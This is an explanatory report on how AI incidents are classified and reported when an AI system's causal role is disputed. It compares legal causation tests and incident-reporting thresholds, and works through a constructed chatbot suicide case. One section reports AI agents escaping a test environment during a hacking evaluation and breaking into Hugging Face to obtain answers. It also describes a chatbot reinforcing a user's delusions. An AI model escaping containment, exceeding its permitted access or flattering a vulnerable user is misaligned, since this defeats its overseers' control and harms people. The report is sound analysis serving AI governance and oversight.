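# Classifying AI incidents when the system's causal role is disputed

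## What it means to dispute an AI system's part in a harm

An AI incident record describes an event in which people were harmed, or nearly harmed, while an AI system was present or in use. It usually names the system, the companies that built and deployed it, and the people harmed, and it gives a short account of what happened, which the parties often dispute. A victim or relative says the system caused the harm, while the company says that the harm would have happened anyway, that somebody misused the product, or that the product had nothing to do with it. Whoever keeps the record still has to classify the event, mostly on far less evidence than a court would hear.

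The best-known public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project whose editors review submissions that come mainly from news reports. Its numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report certain serious incidents to public authorities (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Companies also keep records that outsiders rarely see. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays a report by the news outlet Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Those episodes did not necessarily harm anyone.

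Researchers, journalists and governments use incident totals to gauge how much trouble AI is causing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before. It also gives a monthly peak of 435, in January 2026, for the OECD's monitor. Much of the gap between the two arises because human editors compile the database, while the monitor uses an automated multilingual search. The OECD offers its monitor to policymakers as an evidence base. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses 1,901 incidents to check corporate disclosures. The Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks reports of AI systems escaping their users' control, recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, and is calling on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious cases, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record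 high* (2026).

Counts of AI incidents are important, but their unit is not entirely clear. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that one entry in the AI Incident Database can cover several harms. An entry also does not establish that an AI system caused any of them.

### Four questions in one quarrel

Disputes over an incident tend to run four questions together, and each needs its own evidence.

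- Did the harm occur? The harm event is the injury, death, loss or rights violation itself, described without saying what caused it.
- Was the system involved? Involvement means that the system was in use or in the chain of events, whether or not it made a difference.
- Did the system contribute? Contribution means that it made the harm happen, made it likelier or made it worse.
- Who is to blame? This is a matter of duty, foresight and fault, and the answer may be a person, a company, several of each, or nobody.

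Sometimes people dispute whether harm occurred. Contributors to the AI Incident Database need only give a "plausible argument" that it did, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). In other cases, the dispute is entirely about whether AI was involved. A tracker of AI failures, described in a December 2026 Newsroom America item, lists a court case in which a lawyer denied that generative AI had produced the passage at issue, and the court made no finding that it had. There is no point in asking how much the AI contributed until its involvement is settled.

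An AI system can also contribute to a harm without being to blame for it. One of the database's entries from September 2026 concerns a former police officer in California who pleaded guilty to illegally searching confidential police databases to track a woman and her partners. He reportedly used an automatic licence-plate reader. Nothing suggests that the reader malfunctioned. If he used it to find out where people were, it contributed to the harm, but he is still to blame. The coding rules of *Whose Risks Count?* sensibly class the use of a working system to do harm as misuse and leave aside whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, since that is a legal question.

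People naturally mix judgments of cause with judgments of blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave paid online participants a short story in which a user and an AI system together bring about the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated each on separate scales from 0 to 100 as a cause, as blameworthy and as able to foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without each one's contribution. When the user ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out, participants rated the user well above the AI as a cause (82 against 62) and further above it in blame (87 against 47). Yet their ratings of how likely the outcome would have been without each one did not differ significantly, so they called the user more of a cause even though they saw the two as about equally necessary. When the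 AI chose hacking as the means, they rated it the greater cause (80 against 51). Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the pattern, with participants treating an AI under orders as something like an instrument.

The participants were lay people judging an invented story with all the facts supplied, and trained assessors might do better. But lay people also write and read the news reports that fill the public databases, so the word "caused" in a headline may already reflect a judgement about fault.

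### Necessary, contributing and sufficient causes

The law usually starts with the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Courts ask whether the victim would have been "harmed as she was" but for the defendant's action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* puts it. The US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) gives a baseball example. If the first batter hits a home run and his team wins 1 to 0, the win resulted from the home run, even though good pitching was also necessary. If the team wins 5 to 2, the home run is not a but-for cause of the win.

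An event has many but-for causes, so showing that something else was also necessary does not rule out the AI system as one. The victim's prior weakness does not rule it out by itself either. The Court gives the example of a man already debilitated by several diseases. An act that contributes to his death is a but-for cause if he would have lived without it.

*Burrage* also shows when the test is hard to meet. The expert witnesses called the factor at issue "contributing", but neither could say that the man would have lived without it. One said only that his death would have been much less likely. The Court held that this was not enough under a statute that required the death to "result from" the factor, mainly because the ordinary meaning of those words implies that the death would not have happened otherwise. It added that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute, here one with a twenty-year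 minimum sentence, in the defendant's favour, and that the government's lawyers could not say how large a contribution would have to be to count. The first two arguments have little force for an incident record, which is not bound by the statute's wording and carries no criminal penalty, but the problem of deciding how large a contribution must be still applies.

Incident work therefore mostly needs the looser notion of a contributing factor, one of several conditions that together produced the harm or raised its probability. This notion suits the evidence that experts can give. Its drawback, which the US Supreme Court identified, is that taken literally it includes every factor that contributed to the harm, however slightly. Assessors who use it have to record how large the contribution seems to have been, separately from how confident they are that there was one.

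The but-for test sometimes gives a plainly wrong answer. Suppose a bank runs two separate AI fraud checks and freezes an account if either raises a flag. Both wrongly flag the same customer at the same moment, and she cannot pay her rent. If either check had been absent, the other would still have triggered the freeze, so under the but-for test neither check caused it.

Legal theorists address this with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reconstructs it, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all happened, and that set was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the factor. One flag plus the bank's freezing rule make such a set, so each check counts as a cause. The same paper objects that the test never defines "sufficient". This hardly matters for a rule that a bank has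 written into software, but it matters a great deal for a suicide, because nobody can list a set of conditions that was enough to bring it about.

The claim that a harm "would have happened anyway" can also mislead. Sometimes one cause acts before another that would have produced the same harm. The law then holds the cause that acted responsible, not the one it forestalled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So an AI system may have caused a harm even if a company is right that the harm was coming regardless. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) warns against expecting causes to behave like necessary and sufficient conditions, and suggests treating them as factors that make a causal contribution to an outcome. This report uses "contribution" in a similar sense, but also includes raising the probability of a harm and making it worse.

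### Whether it can, and whether it did

General causation is the question of whether this kind of system can cause this kind of harm in anyone, and specific causation is whether it did so in this case. The distinction is standard in lawsuits over toxic substances, where the plaintiff has to prove both, as Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology*.

Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in general does not establish that it caused a particular smoker's cancer. The *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) cites studies by Doll and Hill in the 1950s, which found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. That finding helped to establish general causation. But nonsmokers also get lung cancer. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about nine in ten of the smokers' lung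 cancer deaths were in excess of the number expected without smoking, but the figures can't be used to identify which deaths those were. The guide places the step from group to individual "beyond the limits of epidemiology", though courts do use probabilities to make it.

There is only early evidence on even the general question of whether chatbots can cause psychiatric harm. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, discuss reports of delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. They cite a Danish review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients with documented harmful effects of chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm. The review's count has no comparison group, so it cannot yield a figure like Doll and Hill's tenfold one. The paper proposes a mechanism in which the chatbot tends to agree with whatever a vulnerable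 user believes. It considers it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability drives people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes the illness worse.

Even a well-documented case can leave a chatbot's causal role unclear. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. In the chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her about her sanity. She had also been short of sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants. Her clinicians called the condition "associated" with AI, and the evidence supported little more than that.

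### A constructed case

The case below is constructed. It describes no real person, and later sections return to it with the same facts.

> A man with a history of depression dies by suicide after four months of daily conversations with a general-purpose chatbot that grew longer over time. Only some of the logs survive. His family says the chatbot encouraged him. The company says that his depression predated the conversations and that the chatbot repeatedly pointed him to help.

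Both sides accept that the harm occurred and that the chatbot was involved, but they disagree about contribution and blame, as in real lawsuits with a similar outline. Their statements do not contradict each other. The illness may have come first, and it may be exactly what made encouragement dangerous. A chatbot can also point a man to help one day and encourage him the next. If the surviving logs show encouragement, the assessor has a candidate for the system's role, meaning how it contributed, but would still need to argue whether it made a difference. The lengthening conversations are also ambiguous, since the chatbot may have deepened his distress or a worsening illness may have driven him to the chatbot.

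An assessor who applies the but-for test needs to state the comparison, or readers won't know which question the verdict answers. One comparison removes the chatbot entirely, which takes away the encouragement but also the pointers to help and whatever comfort he found there. Another removes only the encouragement, which is closer to what the family alleges. Courts sometimes insist on the narrower comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they occasionally, and inconsistently, refuse liability where a harm depended on the defendant's act but not on its culpable aspect.

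Some of the logs are missing, and the lost portion could hold more encouragement or more pointers to help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that the public databases do not collect activity logs or system details, so an outside assessor may have even less evidence than the family does. If the remaining evidence is too thin to judge the system's contribution, the entry should be "unassessable" rather than "unlikely".

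Blaming the company would require further facts, such as what it knew about users in his state and what it had undertaken to do for them. The law usually does not hold people liable for merely failing to prevent a harm unless they had taken on a duty or created the danger. A record could therefore list a failure to act as a contribution to the harm even where a court would find nobody liable.

### Two ways to miscount

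Someone adding up a year of such entries can overcount or undercount the harms to which AI contributed. They overcount if they treat every involvement as a contribution. Both sides in the constructed case accept that the man died and had been using a chatbot, and those two facts alone would then put his death in the total as one that AI caused. As daily use spreads, more people who die of any cause will have been using a chatbot, even if chatbots have no effect on deaths. People make this mistake in good faith. The AI Incident Database admits alleged harms in which an AI system is "implicated", but both Stanford HAI and Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the yearly totals, describe the entries as cases where AI systems "caused or nearly caused" harm.

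The other error is to count only proven contributions. This excludes the constructed case and most others like it, because specific causation can rarely be proven when a person's own illness is a possible cause and part of the record is missing. Contributions that nobody could confirm or rule out are then treated as if they did not happen. The total also depends on record-keeping, so a company that deleted its logs sooner would look safer even though its product harmed just as many people.

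## Deciding whether to admit an event before its cause is known

Database operators and anyone with a legal duty to report must decide how to handle the hypothetical chatbot death long before anyone settles what part the chatbot played. The admission threshold is the degree of suspicion at which an event must or may be recorded. Admitting an event does not imply that the AI contributed to it. Requiring proof of contribution guarantees undercounting, because disputed cases are never admitted.

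Thresholds differ in how strong the link between product and harm must appear, and in whether harm must already have happened. A rule that accepts a weak link can still exclude a dangerous event because nobody was hurt.

### Air accidents and car crashes

The loosest thresholds require almost no view on cause. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines an accident in Annex 13 to its founding convention as an occurrence "associated with the operation of an aircraft" in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains major damage, or it goes missing. The occurrence must take place between the first person boarding and the last one leaving. A passenger's broken hip during turbulence counts as an accident whether the weather, the pilot or a faulty seat belt caused it.

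The aviation definition of an accident does require a little causal judgement. The injury must result from being in the aircraft, from contact with part of it or from its jet blast. Injuries that are self-inflicted, inflicted by other people or due to natural causes, such as a heart attack during a flight, do not count. Investigators can usually sort such cases quickly. The same exclusions would work badly for AI, because excluding self-inflicted injuries would remove every suicide, including those in which a chatbot's contribution is in dispute.

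The US road regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sets a time window for reporting crashes. Its 2021 standing order, whose third amended version took effect in June 2025, requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which driving automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. For driver-assistance systems, where a person must keep watching the road, the crash must also be serious, such as one in which somebody died or an airbag deployed. The company does not have to judge whether the automation contributed. The window also covers crashes in which the system handed back control a second before impact, which a company might otherwise describe as crashes under human control.

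A time window between use and harm works for cars because a crash is sudden and most driving does not end in one. It works badly for a product that people use every day and a harm that builds over months. In a hypothetical population of 10 million daily chatbot users with a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, about 1,000 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and nearly all of them would have used it within a day or two of dying. A rule that admitted every such death would give a regulator a list without indicating which deaths deserved a closer look.

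### Drugs and medical devices

Drug safety specialists classify events by whether somebody suspects the drug caused them. An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient on a drug, and an adverse reaction is an event that somebody suspects the drug of causing. Guideline E2D, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and manufacturers, covers spontaneous reports, which doctors or patients send in unprompted. Under E2D, a spontaneously reported event counts as a reaction even if the relationship is "unknown or unstated", because people seldom write to a drug company about an illness unless they suspect the drug.

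This threshold is so low that companies would be overwhelmed if they had to treat every report as urgent. The guideline therefore reserves the 15-day deadline for reactions that are serious and, in most countries, also unexpected, meaning that the drug's official information does not already describe them. Companies can apply these criteria without settling what caused the event.

US rules for medical devices require slightly more. Under part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer must report an event when information "reasonably suggests" that its device "may have caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury, including through user error. The manufacturer can leave an event out if it has information that would lead a medically qualified person to reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute, but it must keep that information on file. It must also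 report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

Under a no-admission rule in the same part, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event, and the company may expressly deny that the report is an admission. A manufacturer can therefore report a death and contest its responsibility in court without contradicting itself.

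EU device law has a two-stage test. First, there must be an "incident". The definition quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* covers any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, use-error "due to ergonomic features", inadequate information from the manufacturer and any undesirable side-effect. Second, the incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led, "might have led or might lead" to death or a serious deterioration in health. The manufacturer must report a serious incident once it has established a causal relationship or finds one "reasonably possible". If somebody dies, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it.

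### The AI thresholds

The AI Incident Database admits an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", so nobody has to establish either the harm or the system's contribution. The database is voluntary and public, so an event can be included without any company having to acknowledge anything.

The OECD's definition is stricter as written. As the European Commission quotes it, an AI incident is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The OECD classifies an event that could have caused harm but did not as a hazard. The word "use" admits harm from a system that worked as designed, such as a plate reader used by a stalker. But "leads to" has no qualifier for doubt, so read literally, it requires someone to conclude that the system contributed to the harm before the event counts as an incident. The OECD's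 automated monitor cannot apply the definition this literally to a case the parties still dispute.

The EU AI Act borrows much of this language. Under Article 3(49), a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 allows for doubt about the cause. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or puts its name on it, must report immediately after establishing a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it "suspects" a causal relationship, with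 a limit of 10 days. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for infringements spread across several member states. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

The AI rule closely follows the wording of EU device law, but it requires a provider to act when a causal link is reasonably likely, rather than reasonably possible. This makes the AI rule harder to trigger for harms short of death.

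California's SB 53 is narrower again. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a collection of AI laws, developers of frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power, must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury"
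- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in property damage
- loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

None of the first three contains a word like "may" or "suspects". In *Burrage*, the US Supreme Court read "results from" in a criminal drug statute as requiring but-for causation. California's courts need not read a reporting law the same way, but a company's lawyers could cite the case as a reason not to report.

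The table ranks these thresholds from the weakest required link to the strongest. The last column applies each one to the constructed chatbot case, by analogy where the rule governs a different product.

| Scheme | Link between product and harm | Can an event enter without harm? | The constructed chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Automation engaged within 30 seconds before the crash | No, there has to be a crash | Depends on the window: in if it is several days, probably out if it is 30 seconds |
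| ICAO Annex 13 | "associated with the operation of an aircraft" | Yes, for major damage or a missing aircraft | Out, as a self-inflicted injury |
| Spontaneous drug reports (ICH E2D) | Reporting itself implies suspicion | No, there has to be a reaction | In, on the family's complaint |
| AI Incident Database | System "implicated" in an "alleged" harm | Yes, near harms count | In |
| US device reports | "may have caused or contributed" | Yes, for some malfunctions | In |
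| EU device law | Causal relationship "reasonably possible"; for deaths, suspicion | Yes, if it "might have led" to harm | Probably in |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link; for deaths, suspicion | No | Out, because the chatbot is probably not high-risk; otherwise arguably in |
| OECD definition | "directly or indirectly leads to" | No, it is a hazard | Unclear until somebody judges contribution |
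| California SB 53 | "results in" or "causing", for most categories | Only for certain deception | Out |

The company mainly argues that the man's depression came first. That would not exclude the death under the drug rules or the US device rules, because an earlier illness does not rule out the system having contributed. Under the OECD's wording, the same argument could exclude the case for years.

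The EU result depends on the kind of product. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice among the high-risk uses, which also include safety components of regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Its maker may instead fall under Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and the European Commission refers model providers to a code of practice and separate guidelines on how the term applies to them.

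Under California's law, a relative could report to the state the death of one man after months of conversation with an AI system, even though it involved no stolen weights, mass casualties or obvious loss of control. The law requires a reporting channel for the public as well as for developers. The agency must review developers' reports ("shall") but can choose whether to review the public's ("may").

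### The Commission's draft test for cause

Article 73 leaves "causal link" undefined. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, and it published a draft on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Under the draft's main test, an incident or malfunction is a cause when "the harm in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. The draft adds in parentheses "or reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred".

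The first half is the but-for test, and the words "in its concrete form" improve it. Suppose that a hospital's triage system wrongly ranks a dying woman as low risk, and she dies on Tuesday when proper care would have kept her alive until Friday. The error is causal because without it she would not have died on Tuesday. The phrase does not help with the bank whose two fraud checks wrongly flag the same customer at once. If two companies supplied the checks, each could truthfully conclude that its own error made no difference, and neither would report the incident.

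The parenthesis is harder to interpret because the draft treats "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as one standard, when they are different. Suppose a system raises the yearly risk of some harm from 2 in 10,000 users to 3 in 10,000. On the simplest assumptions, about one in three of the harmed users would have escaped harm without the system, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. A provider that takes "more probable" to mean more likely than not would report none of these cases, while a provider that goes by "reasonably likely" might report all of them.

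The draft guidance could also lead providers to count uncertainty about causation twice. Article 73 already lowers the bar to a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, and the draft includes a further probability in its definition of a causal link. A provider could then ask whether it is reasonably likely that the harm would probably not have occurred without the system, a test nobody can apply consistently. For deaths, the Act requires only a suspicion of a causal link, but the draft's summary of the deadlines leaves this out, so a provider that read only the guidance could wait until a link was reasonably likely. The final version should add the suspicion standard to that summary.

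The draft also counts a system as a cause only when people use it for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and when the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. This makes admitting an event depend on what the provider should have expected, which is close to the question of blame, though the limit seems sensible because few people would want a report every time someone used a tool in a bizarre way. The provider also makes this judgement itself, when it has a strong incentive to find the user's behaviour surprising.

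Cases of overreliance show how much room "indirect causation" leaves for interpretation. One of the European Commission draft's examples is a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis. The physician erred too, but the Commission evidently expects errors of that kind. It is less clear whether the term covers a physician who ignored a warning on the screen, or a tired one who accepted forty results in a row without looking. US device law avoids the problem by listing user error as a form of contribution, so the event is reported first and people argue about the user's role afterwards.

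Another passage describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A chatbot that agrees with a desperate user may be doing what its training made it do, so its provider could argue that there was no deviation. The draft's list of examples includes "unexpected system behaviour", which may be broad enough to cover this case, but the OECD's plain word "use" would have avoided the argument.

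The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of vague or undefined terms in the Act's definition. The draft narrows some of them. For example, it limits reportable rights infringements to those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity would count, but one applicant's complaint might not.

### Whether the duty applies yet

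The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of its guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by early December 2026. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, when the reporting duty was due to start. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending EU law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

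It is unclear whether the delay also postpones incident reporting. White & Case reads the delay as limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so on that reading it still applies from 2 August 2026. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III. Until December 2027, the duty may therefore be formally in force but clearly bind few or no providers. A company that wants to be safe would prepare to report now. A low number of Article 73 reports in 2026 or 2027 would not be evidence that high-risk systems are doing little harm.

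The Article 55 duty for general-purpose models does not depend on these dates, and in 2026 the EU began to test it.

### An incident whose cause nobody disputed

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents had escaped a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking skills and apparently broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Unlike in the chatbot case, everybody agreed that the AI system had carried out the break-in. The incident stayed off the mandatory record, at least in California, because of the kind of harm involved.

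A California official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm of a specified kind, and this break-in injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, which left only the deception category. Arnold and Llerena find each element of that category uncertain. The agents got around their developer's restrictions, but it is debatable whether that was deception or just using every available means. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy, because one break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties.

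KQED, a public broadcaster, gives a simpler reason but overstates the law in saying that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena's reading, that the exclusion arguably does not apply, fits the wording better. The choice between these readings makes little practical difference if the event fails on another element anyway.

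In the EU, OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree on whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, call the question unclear, since the attack killed or injured nobody and arguably caused none of the other listed harms. They add that Commission guidance interprets serious incidents to include cybersecurity breaches, but that the guidance is not binding. The AI Office also knew about a second incident, known as RubyGems, but OpenAI submitted no formal report of it, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

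A researcher who used California's mandatory reports to count how often AI agents escape their developers' control would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta think that no breakout so far has clearly met the state's reporting standard, and laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 use essentially the same definition. The public learned of the break-in because the victim and the developer chose to disclose it. If the same containment failure had let the agents reach a hospital and hurt a patient, the loss-of-control category would probably have applied. When a threshold requires actual harm, whether an escape is counted therefore depends on luck as well as safety.

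### What it costs to admit on suspicion

Arnold and Llerena make the main case for a low threshold. A company often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or shows a wider danger, until somebody investigates. Reports are meant to start that investigation, so a law should not require companies to answer those questions before reporting. Their argument is about security incidents, but it applies more strongly to harms whose cause the parties dispute, because in those cases the system's contribution is still unknown.

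Early admission can also preserve evidence. Under Article 73, until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft lists changes to log files among such alterations. In the constructed case, where only some of the logs survive, a similar duty in the first days might have preserved enough of them to assess the chatbot's part.

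Regulators usually object that they would receive too many reports that need no action. The Commission's draft defends its focus on serious incidents as a way to filter these out. A spokesperson for California's emergency agency told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 was not to have AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident". The concern is reasonable, because if OpenAI and Anthropic really are examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, nobody in a state office could read a report on each. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, which would need some limit on which near misses count.

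A regulator can limit the volume of reports without filtering by cause. Drug safety regulators filter by how serious and unexpected a reaction is, and the US crash-reporting order sets a minimum severity for crashes involving driver assistance. Both criteria can be applied on the day of the event with little argument. A causal filter selectively removes cases with missing logs, a prior illness or a company that contests the facts. It therefore seems better to be strict about the severity of the harm or near harm and lenient about the certainty of the causal link. The threshold also depends on the reporting system's purpose, since an early-warning system can tolerate far more false alarms than one whose reports lead directly to penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that existing proposals conflict in their design choices and policy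 goals.

The burden on companies depends mostly on what a first report has to contain. SB 53 requires the date, a short plain statement of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. That is perhaps a page, though a lawyer could need some time to write the reasons because the definition is so contested. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the emergency, with periodic reports for less urgent events. Nobody has good figures on what such reporting costs AI companies, so claims that the burden would be crushing or trivial are guesses.

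Fear of liability is probably the hardest obstacle to reporting to remove. A company that writes "our chatbot may have contributed to a death" will expect to see the sentence in a lawsuit. The US device rule addresses this directly, and the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models does something similar by specifying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Even if a report can't be treated as a confession, a regulator can still act on the facts in it. After OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta write. By November the Commission was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since, as Uuk (2026) relays in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That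 may well be the right response, but other companies will have noticed that reporting led to more questions.

GovAI proposes piloting a stronger protection than the no-admission rule: safe harbours, which would shield companies from some consequences if they report early and candidly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and provides for anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. This secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how anyone classified a case. The no-admission rule has fewer drawbacks, so it makes sense to adopt it first for disputed harms. It lets a company report a suspicion while the family, the company and the regulator still disagree about the cause.

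## How drug safety scores a single case

Once a regulator or company has accepted an event on suspicion, someone has to judge whether the suspected product contributed to it. Drug safety specialists call this structured judgement of a single case causality assessment. They face much the same difficulties as people assessing a disputed AI incident. The patient was usually ill before taking the drug, other things changed at the same time, and the records are often incomplete.

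Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, sort the methods into three families:

- Expert judgement, also called global introspection. One or more specialists weigh everything they know about the case and choose a category.
- Algorithms. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and the answers determine the category through a points total or a flowchart.
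- Bayesian calculation. The assessor starts from a probability drawn from population data and revises it using the facts of the case.

No method is generally accepted. The two most common are the Naranjo scale, which is an algorithm, and the WHO-UMC system, which guides expert judgement.

Both use dechallenge and rechallenge. Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the effect fades, and rechallenge means restarting it to see whether the effect returns. Seeing both happen is about as close as a doctor can get to an experiment on one patient. But doctors seldom restart a drug on purpose after a severe reaction, because the reaction could recur.

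### The Naranjo scale

In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981), Naranjo, Busto and colleagues present a ten-question scale meant to be quick enough for routine use, since earlier algorithms were long and detailed. The assessor answers each question with "yes", "no" or "do not know" and adds up the points. The table gives the points as they appear in the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, a one-page version of the form, with the questions slightly reworded.

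| | Question | Yes | No | Do not know | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Whether the drug can cause this reaction in anyone |
| 2 | Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Order in time |
| 3 | Did the reaction improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Dechallenge |
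| 4 | Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Rechallenge |
| 5 | Could other causes have produced the reaction on their own? | −1 | +2 | 0 | Rival explanations |
| 6 | Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | Whether the reaction needs the drug at all |
| 7 | Did tests find toxic concentrations of the drug in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Whether the exposure was high enough to poison |
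| 8 | Was the reaction worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Whether the effect follows the dose |
| 9 | Did the patient react similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Whether this patient is susceptible |
| 10 | Did any objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Whether the harm event occurred |

Totals run from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The total measures confidence that the drug contributed to the reaction, not how severe the reaction was or how much of it the drug accounts for.

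The scale adds up answers to different kinds of questions. Question 1 is about general causation and question 10 is about whether the harm happened, while most of the others are about specific causation. A photographed rash therefore scores one point higher than an unphotographed one, even though the photograph may not help identify the cause.

A more serious weakness is that "do not know" always scores zero, and the scale has no category for cases that can't be assessed. An assessor who knows nothing about a case and answers "do not know" to all ten questions gets a total of 0, which means "doubtful". An assessor with a full file that points to another cause may get the same total.

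### Scoring an ordinary rash

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, to a woman with a fever and a sore throat. On the fifth day an itchy rash spreads across her trunk. She stops the drug, the doctor examines the rash, and it fades within three days. She has never taken an antibiotic of this type before.

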